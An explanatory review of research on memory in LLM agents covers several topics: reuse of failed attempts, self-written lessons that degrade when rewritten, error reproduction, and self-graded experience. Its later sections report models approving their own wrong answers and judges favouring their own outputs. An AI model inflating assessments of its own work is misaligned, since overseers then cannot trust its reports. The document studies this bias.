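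Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested whether the record of a failed attempt can help an agent by itself. They used Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld's simulated household chores and ScienceWorld's text-based school science experiments. They first trained it on easy kinds of task with records of similar tasks in its context, so that it could learn to use such records. Then, without changing its weights further, they gave it harder kinds of task that it hadn't trained on, along with records of first attempts at those tasks.

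All 61 first attempts at the household chores had failed, yet records of them substantially improved the trained model's results. A failed attempt can still contain useful information, such as where an object is or which commands the simulator accepts. The simulator provided feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, so the model didn't have to judge this itself.

In ScienceWorld, where 62 of the 64 first attempts had failed, the records made the model's results worse. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the model's science training was too narrow for it to learn how to use imperfect records. If so, the model needs the skill to tell which parts of a record are worth reusing, even when failures are stored and labelled correctly.

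The failed attempts may also have come from a weaker version of the model. Before training, Ministral solved none of the harder chores, which matches the 61 failures. Ordinary training without records raised its success rate on them to 34.4%, so the trained model may have been learning from errors it would no longer make. The experiment used only one earlier round of attempts, so it doesn't show whether an agent would keep improving as its records accumulated.

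## What happens when an agent writes down its own lessons?

The records that Ferraz and colleagues reused contained whole attempts, including the useless steps. An agent can instead write a short lesson after each attempt and read only the lesson next time. A lesson takes up less context and can apply to tasks that look quite different from the original. But the agent has to infer the lesson, and it can infer the wrong one even with reliable feedback on whether the attempt succeeded.

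### From one attempt to the next

After the agent attempts a task and learns the outcome, it writes a lesson, which the software stores. When a related task comes up, the software retrieves the lesson and puts it in the agent's context for the next attempt. The agent can then write another lesson from the record of that attempt.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this loop formally. Let $M_k$ be the stored trajectories and outcomes before task $\tau_k$, and $S_k$ the stored lessons. Then

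$$C_k = R(\tau_k, M_k \cup S_k, B), \qquad e_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_k, C_k), \qquad s = \phi(H)$$

Here $R$ retrieves material up to a budget $B$, and the model produces the trajectory $e_k$ with its weights $\theta$ frozen. The last expression is the writing step, where $\phi$ turns a selection $H$ of the stored records into a lesson $s$.

An error can enter at $\phi$ even if every stored outcome is right. The shop's agent could infer from the manager's correct March total that "all prices are in cents". If the software retrieves this note in June for a question about office chairs, the agent divides by 100 and reports chair sales of $52 instead of $5,200.

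### The case for keeping experience

*Reflexion* (2023) was an early version of the loop. The environment returns a score or a success-or-failure signal, and the model turns this into a written summary that goes into its context for the next attempt. On ALFWorld's household chores, success rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. The paper also reports gains of 20% on HotPotQA, a question-answering test, and up to 11% on HumanEval, a programming test. The method used reliable feedback, such as the answer key that Huang and colleagues identified.

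Newer systems carry lessons over to different tasks. ACE, the playbook system from Continual Learning Bench, can run with or without access to correct answers. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on chores in ALFWorld. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of them without memory, 79% with ACE alone and 85% with ACE plus correct answers.

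*ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts general strategies from both successes and failures, and reports better results with less repeated exploration. The method works especially well when the agent attempts a task several times, because it can then compare attempts that went differently. Such a system needs some way to tell successes from failures, and if the agent makes that judgment, the feedback is self-graded.

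An agent can also benefit from experience without writing lessons. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave agents a few human examples and a set of training tasks. The software stored an attempt only if the environment confirmed it succeeded, and retrieved relevant parts of the stored attempts at each decision in a later task. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 75% to 79% on database queries, and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements. The ALFWorld gain was larger than the gain from switching to the stronger GPT-4o.

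Yet some of the stored successes caused failures when agents reused them, because the original attempt had succeeded in spite of a bad decision. To find these, Sarukkai and colleagues gave each trajectory $\tau$ a score:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is how often the software retrieved the trajectory during that task. Keeping only the best-scoring trajectory for each training task raised Wordcraft success from 64% to 72%, though it made little difference on ALFWorld. The score is a rough guide, since a good trajectory that the software retrieves mostly for hard tasks will score badly.

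Chance also mattered, as five runs of the same procedure on the database task ended with noticeably different success rates. Early examples influence later attempts, and the agent stores the successful ones as new examples, so small initial differences grow. An agent's later experience can therefore depend on its first few successes, even when every stored attempt really did succeed.

### Memory that helps and then harms

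Many memory systems revise their lessons after each new attempt. Zhang and colleagues studied how this affects the lessons over a long period. Their main experiments used successful attempts or correct solutions, so that bad experience couldn't cause any decline.

Memory often helped at first and then got worse. On WebShop, agents using a system called Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 when their lessons came from 8 examples. When the lessons came from 128 examples, they scored 0.20, the same as agents without memory.

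The researchers studied this more closely using grid puzzles based on ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the agent has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. The puzzles came from six families that differ in which objects change, such as the largest object or whatever lies inside a frame.

GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those 19 and retry the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it solved 18. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, which the paper calls streaming, it solved only 10 after ten rounds.

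The paper's abstract gives 54% as GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles, but the main text gives 54% as its accuracy. The abstract is wrong, because GPT-5.4 got 10 out of 19 right, which is an accuracy of 52.6% and a failure rate of about 47%.

In ten repetitions, average accuracy was 55.8% with streaming and 70.0% with one pass. Even the one-pass result is far below the original 100%, probably in part because the researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once won't necessarily solve it every time. The 14-point gap between the two methods is better evidence, because both were tested on the same puzzles.

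The researchers also tested a broader set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. The number of puzzles it solved at least once in ten runs fell from 33 to 22 and then to 20.

Average accuracy fell only slightly after the first round, but the lessons seem to have made GPT-5.4 more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. If it was right 55.1% of the time across all 33 puzzles but never solved 11 of them, it must have averaged about 83% on the other 22.

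### What the rewriting loses

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which part of the updating did the damage. They gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 puzzles with correct solutions and varied what it could do with its lessons. They then tested it on new puzzles:

| What the agent kept | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons, which it could rewrite at every update | 43.2% |
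| Lessons it could only add to, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Lessons it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Lessons it could only add to, with the old ones hidden while it wrote | 70.0% |
| The correct programs themselves | 76.6% |

The agent did worse with every set of lessons than with the unprocessed solutions, so it lost something useful as soon as it summarised the solutions. It did even worse when it could see its old lessons while writing new ones, presumably because it built on earlier mistakes.

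The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Banning rewriting added 7 points, while hiding the old lessons added another 20. The effect of hiding them also reversed when the agent saw eight puzzles at each update instead of one. The three middle results have no margins of error, so their exact order is uncertain.

The length of the context doesn't explain the decline. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points. Better prompting recovered part of the loss. For an agent with badly degraded lessons, an automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt instructed the agent to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the agent's own reasoning.

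In all these experiments, the researchers' software decided when the agent updated its lessons. Perhaps a capable agent would do better if it managed its own memory. To test this, the researchers gave four strong models full control over their notes, including the freedom to revise or delete anything, and tested each on 50 puzzles:

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
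| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Measuring the decline from each model's peak exaggerates it, and GPT-5.5 at its peak solved only one more puzzle than it did without memory. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each solved five fewer puzzles than they did without memory, GLM solved the same number, and Sonnet 5 solved four more. With only 50 puzzles, differences of that size could be due to chance. The table shows that strong models can lose much of what they gained, but it doesn't show that long-running memory is usually worse than none.

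The abstract also claims that agents that could choose whether to consolidate their records were twice as accurate as agents that had to. Ten-run averages for GPT-5.4 don't support this. After 400 puzzles, the agents with a choice scored higher than those without one when updating after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when updating after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%) or every 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

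### Are lessons better than the records they came from?

If written lessons are worth having, they should beat the records they came from. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some agents a log of past attempts, with no lessons that combined different attempts. These are the results on ALFWorld, averaged over four repetitions:

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 50.5% |
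| Full log of past attempts | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| 16 attempts from the log | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| ACE, without correct answers | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

The full log worked much better than any kind of lesson. ACE still helped both models a lot. The other two systems helped GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with them than with no memory.

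The logs held a summary of each attempt, so they weren't entirely raw. The comparison on these tasks is therefore stronger evidence against merging attempts than against summarising them one at a time. The advantage of unprocessed records is clearer in the grid puzzles, where the agents had the actual programs.

Written lessons sometimes worked best. On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, ACE gave the best result for two of the four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68% of tasks without memory, at most 70% with logs and 74% with ACE. Qwen3.5-27B did best with the version of ACE that had access to the correct answers.

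### How correct experience becomes a wrong lesson

Zhang and colleagues read through the stored lessons and found three ways in which they went wrong.

Agents grouped experiences that didn't belong together. After ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory contained a single lesson, which was to find a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave the agent a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Its program was right on all ten test grids without memory, but with the lesson it looked for a frame and got all ten wrong.

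Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. Some ALFWorld chores require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. After 20 updates, the memory correctly linked the lamp to those chores. After 200, it had 38 entries, and 21 of them began with an instruction to always light targets with the desk lamp while planning and fetching. Only 8 of the 48 test chores involved examining an object under a lamp. Over the whole run, the strongest agent that used this memory fell from 41 completed chores to 22, only three more than it completed without memory.

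In that experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the original lessons and the much smaller GPT-5-nano updated them, so a stronger model might have kept the condition for longer. But GPT-5.4 made the same kind of error with the grid puzzles. In the shop, this error would turn "electronics prices are in cents" into "prices are in cents".

Lessons could also be too narrow. When the researchers repeatedly gave an agent puzzles from one family, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. It had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of the examples instead of the general method.

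In another run, GPT-5.4 could see both successful and failed programs, with the failures clearly labelled. The researchers expected this to help it remove bad lessons, but two of its five final lessons described shifting strokes within letter-like shapes, which no puzzle had required. The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that kept appearing in the failed programs.

Correct feedback therefore doesn't guarantee correct lessons. A reliable test can confirm that a program worked, but the agent still has to infer why it worked and where else the method will apply, and in these experiments it often inferred wrongly.

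### When a bad lesson produces its own evidence

An agent may also relearn a wrong lesson after someone deletes it. Suppose the manager finds the note "all prices are in cents" and deletes it, but nobody notices that the June report on office chairs was wrong. The record of that report still shows the agent dividing by 100. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it sees that it divided by 100 in both a report on electronics and the one on chairs, and again concludes that all prices are in cents.

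Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They split its probability each time an agent writes a lesson into three parts:

$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent is working from at least one record of an attempt made with a bad lesson in context, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and $\eta$ is the chance that the software stores it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the agent stores a bad lesson in this way 10% of the time. Reducing any of the three to zero would break the cycle, since $P$ would then be zero. The formula doesn't show that errors compound, and the paper avoids claiming this.

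The evidence that agents reproduce errors in practice is indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as bad if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from records involving a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

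But a good lesson will be flagged if the software retrieves it mainly for hard tasks, and later lessons about those tasks will tend to be flagged too. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't establish cause and that they had not checked the totals against the underlying logs.

A small controlled experiment tested the direct effect of wrong lessons. GPT-5.5 wrote matching correct and incorrect instructions for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks with no instructions, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The correct instructions clearly helped, but the drop with the incorrect ones was about one task and could be due to chance.

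In this experiment, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a wrong rule comes back after it is deleted, though error reproduction is plausible. To test this, researchers would have to plant a false rule, let an agent act on it, delete the rule, and see whether the agent infers it again from its own records.

### Using a lesson once

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent writes guidance for one task and then throws it away. It keeps only the records of its attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, the software usually retrieves up to five similar attempts. The agent then either reads them as they are or turns them into reusable actions, a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. The software chooses among these options mainly by how well each worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call that writing guidance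 requires.

The researchers compared this with a version that stored its guidance for later tasks:

| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

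Discarding guidance was better in all four cases. When the models kept their guidance, Llama gained almost nothing from memory, while Qwen still got most of the benefit.

These results don't show that discarding guidance works by stopping the agent from reproducing errors, because discarding also keeps it from retrieving old lessons that don't fit, and fresh guidance is specific to the current task. Errors can still carry over, since bad guidance can affect the trajectory, which stays in memory and may mislead the agent when it next writes guidance.

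The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates the paper's results. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents averaged 40.6% without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons, 53.5% with stored trajectories and 59.9% with Anti-Persistence. Agents with stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all nine. For Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld, keeping both lessons and trajectories gave the best average, 56.3% against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

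Another option is to check lessons before storing them. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons on WebShop, the success rate of an agent with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so lessons that pass a reasonable check can still interfere with guidance written for a particular task.

### Why some compression is still necessary

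Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can't keep all its unprocessed records forever, even if they work better than lessons, because they would eventually outgrow its fixed context window. Lessons can outgrow it too. In one of their experiments, this eventually happened to an agent that could add lessons but couldn't see or merge its old ones.

Storing records takes few resources, so the agent could keep all of them and read only a few. Its success depends on which ones the software retrieves, and on how many. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next with Anti-Persistence succeeded 86.0% of the time with a retrieval limit of one trajectory, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra trajectories were less relevant and diluted the useful ones. Yet Zhang and colleagues' agents did much better on the same benchmark with their full log than with 16 attempts, so there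 is no obvious best number.

Retrieving records also can't replace comparing them. No single report in the shop shows that electronics prices are in cents and furniture prices are in dollars. The agent has to compare two reports to see this, and if it doesn't write down what it finds, it has to repeat the comparison next time.

Some ways of compressing experience do less harm than others. In the grid puzzles, agents that had to update their lessons reached 59.0% after 400 puzzles when they updated after every 32 new examples, and 43.2% when they updated after every one. Larger batches seem to help because the agent can see which puzzles belong together. Writing separate lessons for each type of task also helped, as did deleting old lessons instead of rewriting them. None of these methods worked as well as using the unprocessed solutions.

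Zhang and colleagues recommend writing lessons selectively and keeping the original records as evidence. In the shop, the agent would store "electronics prices are in cents" with the March rows that support it. If a later rewrite drops the word "electronics", the agent can check those rows and see that none of them is for an office chair.

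## What happens when an agent grades its own experience?

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a task even when it knows whether it succeeded, and often it doesn't know. When the shop's software accepts the March report but the manager doesn't reply, the agent has to decide for itself whether to learn from the attempt. Some memory systems have the agent, or another language model, grade each attempt, and they store or trust only the attempts that pass. Whether errors then fade, persist or spread depends largely on which ones the grader lets through.

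### A small model of filtering

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a share $e$ of an agent's experiences is wrong, and the grader keeps a share $t$ of the right ones and a share $k$ of the wrong ones. The odds of error (the number of wrong experiences for each right one) then change as follows:

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{k}{t}$$

If 30 of an agent's 100 experiences are wrong, a grader that approves 90% of the right ones ($t = 0.9$) and half of the wrong ones ($k = 0.5$) keeps 63 right ones and 15 wrong ones. The share of errors in the agent's memory falls from 30% to 19% because the grader approves right experiences more often than wrong ones.

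If the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones, then $k = t$ and the share of errors stays at 30%, however strict the grader is. The share grows only if $k$ is greater than $t$. This could happen if the grader favors confident answers and the agent is most confident when it is wrong. In the shop, an agent that never questions the unit gives a total without caveats, while one that notices the overpriced cable may end by saying it doubts the column. A grader that rewards confidence would keep the first attempt and discard the second.

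To follow the errors over several rounds, we need to assume something about how memory affects the agent. The simplest assumption is that the next round's error rate equals the share of errors kept. Each round then multiplies the odds by $k/t$ again:

| Grader | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours right answers ($t = 0.9$, $k = 0.5$) | 30% | 19% | 12% | 7% |
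| Can't tell the difference ($k = t$) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Favours errors ($t = 0.6$, $k = 0.9$) | 30% | 39% | 49% | 59% |

The assumption is crude because it lets a decent grader drive errors towards zero, although even an agent with a perfect memory would make mistakes on new tasks. But under this assumption, an agent that stores everything has $k = t = 1$ and keeps the same error rate, so a lack of checking isn't enough to make errors grow.

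Errors compound only if something in the process favours them. The grader may share the agent's blind spots and approve the very mistakes the agent tends to make. The agent may rely more on memories that it has overrated. Or it may imitate stored errors so readily that one bad example outweighs several good ones. For example, if 30% of records are wrong and an agent reads four at random, copying any mistake it sees, it will fail 76% of the time.

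### Agents imitate what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how what an agent stores in memory affects its later work. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another predicted the path a car should take over the next few seconds, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent started with 100 to 180 example solutions and then worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks.

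The researchers compared four rules for adding new attempts to the memory:

| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues call the last rule "strict", but unlike the language model's grading, it uses verified feedback, which brings $k$ close to zero without lowering $t$. Making the language model stricter might not help. If it rejected half of the right attempts it now accepts and half of the wrong ones, $k/t$ would stay the same and the agent would just have a smaller memory.

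Storing every attempt hurt two of the agents and made almost no difference to the third, the hospital agent. That agent got 83% of its answers wrong with the original examples and 87% wrong when it also stored all its own attempts. This fits the model. The agent's memory filled up with failures, but its error rate rose only slightly because it was already failing most of the time.

For this agent, the language model's approval was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The memory grew by 1,781 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the records that passed this filter were wrong. Accuracy still nearly doubled. Part of the gain may have come from the larger memory, which contains more examples that resemble the current question, but the agent that stored everything had that advantage too and did much worse.

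The driving agent did worse with self-graded memory than with its original examples. The judge was told to check whether the planned path generally headed towards the goal, stayed in the permitted area and avoided collisions. The researchers counted a path as successful only if it stayed close to the correct one, so the judge could follow its instructions and still approve failures. Both filters added about 1,000 driving records, so the difference in results came from which attempts they kept, not how many.

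Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. The more closely a task resembles one in memory, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This correlation doesn't prove that the agent is imitating its memory, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the outputs in the retrieved driving examples with the correct paths. The agent did better with the corrected examples. When it stored everything, or everything the judge approved, the gap between its performance with and without corrections grew during the run. With the verified filter, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

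This is direct evidence that stored errors can cause later ones and that the damage can build up. In the shop, April's agent could copy a working query and the word "dollars" from the March report. Wang and colleagues point out that a stored record preserves what the agent did but doesn't guarantee that it was correct.

A poor grader can also damage an agent's memory when its grades determine which records are deleted. Xiong and colleagues had agents remove records that had often led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged those results, but rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they were checked against the known answers.

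### When the agent overrates its mistakes

Some systems store every attempt along with a score, and the agent treats the score as a sign of how far to trust it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what happens when the agent sets that score itself. Let $r_i$ be the agent's grade for memory $i$ and $U_i$ its true value, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The agent's bias on that memory is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. With $n_i$ for how often the agent reuses the memory, the researchers define an "Echo Gap" by two conditions:

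$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

The two conditions are that the agent overrates its wrong memories on average, and that it relies most on the ones it overrates most. The first is easy to meet, since any grader that ever approves a wrong answer will do so. The second matters more, because it lets grading mistakes affect later behaviour.

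On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These rates are estimates of $k$. The researchers warn against using them to rank the models, because they didn't check each model's answers in the same way. Haiku's rate is also uncertain. The researchers used a set of 300 of its answers for other tests. Haiku had approved 144 of these, but only 15 of those were right, so it approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in that set.

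Asadolahi and colleagues then prove a theorem about how much inflated scores increase the influence of errors. They define a memory's influence as the probability that the software retrieves it multiplied by the weight the agent gives it. Suppose there are $W$ wrong memories and $R$ right ones. An honest grader scores wrong memories 0 and right ones 1, while an inflated grader scores the wrong ones $b$, which is at most 1. If the software retrieves each memory with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, inflation multiplies the influence of the wrong memories by

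$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}} \;\le\; e^{b/T}$$

A smaller $T$ makes retrieval favour high scores more strongly. With 30 wrong memories, 70 right ones and $T = 0.5$, accurate grading gives the wrong memories 5.5% of retrievals. If the agent gives all the wrong memories full marks ($b = 1$), their share rises to 30%, about 5.5 times as much.

Inflation can have an effect even when the software ignores scores and retrieves memories only by similarity. If the agent can see the scores, it may trust an overrated error more. With $\tau(b)$ for the weight it gives a memory with score $b$, the influence of the error grows by

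$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$$

Suppose an agent weights memories marked right at 0.8 and memories marked wrong at 0.2. A wrong memory that is marked right will then have four times as much influence on the agent as it would if it were marked correctly.

The theorem compares inflated scores with honest ones, but it doesn't show that errors grow over time. In the numerical example, wrong memories made up 30% of retrievals under full inflation, the same as their share of the memory. In the theorem, an error never scores higher than a right answer, so inflation can cancel the benefit of grading but can't push errors above the share they would have without scores. This upper limit corresponds to $k = t$ in the filtering model.

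### Did errors compound in the database test?

To look for growth over time, the researchers used BIRD, a test in which models answer questions by writing database queries in SQL. The agent worked through 1,534 questions. For each one, it retrieved the four most similar earlier attempts and its own verdicts on them, then planned and wrote a query. It graded the query without seeing the right answer and stored the result. The researchers ran the test with the questions in two different orders.

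The agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly on average with self-graded memory and 52.4% without memory. Self-graded experience didn't make the agent worse overall, but the gain may be due to chance, since it amounts to about 25 questions and the researchers give no margin of error for it.

Asadolahi and colleagues nevertheless argue that errors compounded inside the memory. They use the odds model with a more realistic link between memory and behaviour. If $p$ is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, the agent's error rate on new questions is

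$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

where $e_0$ is the error rate with a clean memory and $\kappa$ measures how much bad memories hurt. They estimated $e_0 = 0.32$ and $\kappa = 0.38$ from the agent's records. The grader approved 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. With no feedback from memory to behaviour, these numbers imply that 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. With feedback, the share settles at 45%. The observed share was 42%, and the researchers conclude that the loop raised corruption to 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been.

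That conclusion depends on the figure of 32% for an agent with a clean memory, which no agent in the test had. The agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If its attempts had gone through the same grader, the share of errors among those approved would have been

$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 43\%$$

This almost matches the observed 42% without assuming any compounding. The grader barely separated right from wrong, so the error rate in the memory was only slightly lower than the agent's would have been anyway.

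The estimate of $\kappa$ may also be too high. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved memories was a trusted error, and on 61% when all of them were. But the software retrieves similar questions, and questions that resemble ones the agent got wrong are probably harder for it. For example, a badly labelled column could cause errors in both the old questions and the new one, even if the agent ignored its memory. The relationship held within each of three difficulty levels, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the levels are too broad to rule it out.

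A direct intervention gives better evidence. The researchers built a version called LUCID that marked a stored attempt as untrustworthy if the query crashed or took too long, gave different results when run twice, returned nothing useful, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. None of these checks uses the right answer. About 90% of flagged attempts were wrong, compared with 46% of all attempts. With the corrected scores, the agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly, 2.9 points more than an otherwise identical agent using its own scores, so trusting bad memories did lower accuracy.

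The size of that effect is uncertain. The gain was 1.9 points with one order of questions and 3.9 with the other, and *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites separate work in which the results of self-improving agents varied a lot between runs and task orders. Asadolahi and colleagues don't name the model that answered the SQL questions. They also didn't test an agent with fully correct scores, which would show how much self-grading lowers performance in total, or one with randomly lowered scores, which would show how much the gain depends on choosing the right memories. Their preprint supports the claim that self-graded memory can preserve errors and limit an agent's performance, but it doesn't show that the agent's error rate rose above its starting level.

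### A second opinion with the same blind spots

The obvious remedy is to have another model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this works only if the checker tracks the truth and its errors are independent of the agent's bias. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption. If $V_i$ is the checker's score for a memory, its error is $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$. They split that error into a part that repeats the agent's bias and a part unrelated to it:

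$$\nu = \beta b + \eta$$

If $\beta = 1$, the checker overrates the same memories by the same amount, and moving the stored scores towards its scores can't remove the bias. For $\beta$ below 1, the best possible adjustment reduces the variance of the bias by

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\eta)}$$

With $\text{Var}(b) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(\eta) = 0.25$, a fully independent checker removes 80% of the variance, and one that repeats half of the agent's bias removes 50%. Less overlap is better, but a checker that shares some of the agent's bias can still be useful, so the researchers overstate their result when they call independence a necessary condition.

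Recalibrating the scores can't replace a checker. If a right answer and a wrong one both have a score of 1, any formula that uses only the score will give them the same new value. To tell them apart, the system needs more evidence about each answer.

The researchers tried several checkers on Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers:

| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's bias |
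|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A checker that looked up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

A larger model from a different company was more accurate than a smaller one but no more independent of Haiku's bias. Averaging three models didn't help, because it removes only the errors they don't share. The checker that looked up evidence did far better than the others, but it was both more accurate and more independent, so we can't tell how much each property contributed. For factual questions, looking up the evidence also comes close to having the answer key.

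Graders may also favour their own work for reasons other than shared ignorance. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing or hiding which model had written each answer changed this bias by only about 8%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the models it covers, which handle images as well as text, though it was relatively weak in GPT-4o. In most pairings of different Qwen models, the judge also favoured the other model's output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges also favour models that behave like them, so a grader from another family isn't necessarily neutral.

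Some newer models show little favouritism. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Haiku 4.5 clearly did, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. In a test described in the newsletter article *The Quiet Bundling*, neither of the coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, rated code from its own company more favourably.

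These tests measure whether a grader favors a particular name, not whether it shares the agent's blind spots. A grader without that bias could still make the same wrong guess as the agent about the shop's prices.

Self-preference doesn't always make a memory worse. If every attempt comes from the same agent and the grader raises all its ratings equally, their order doesn't change. The memory gets worse when $k$ rises faster than $t$. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in code, where models inflated the ratings of their own wrong solutions more than those of their right ones.

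### When self-grading is good enough

Self-graded experience has produced clear gains on some tasks. *ReasoningBank*, which extracts strategies from past attempts, uses a language model to label each attempt a success or a failure without access to the right answer. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, it raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On software repairs, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4.

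On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time when it used lessons only from successes and 49.7% when it also used lessons from failures. A grader that catches some failed attempts can therefore help both by keeping them from being treated as successes and by letting the agent learn from them as failures.

Asadolahi and colleagues accept these gains. In their view, self-grading helps when an attempt that looks right usually is right, and becomes risky when attempts that look right are often wrong. For example, a website often shows whether an order went through, but a database query that adds up the wrong unit looks the same as a correct one.

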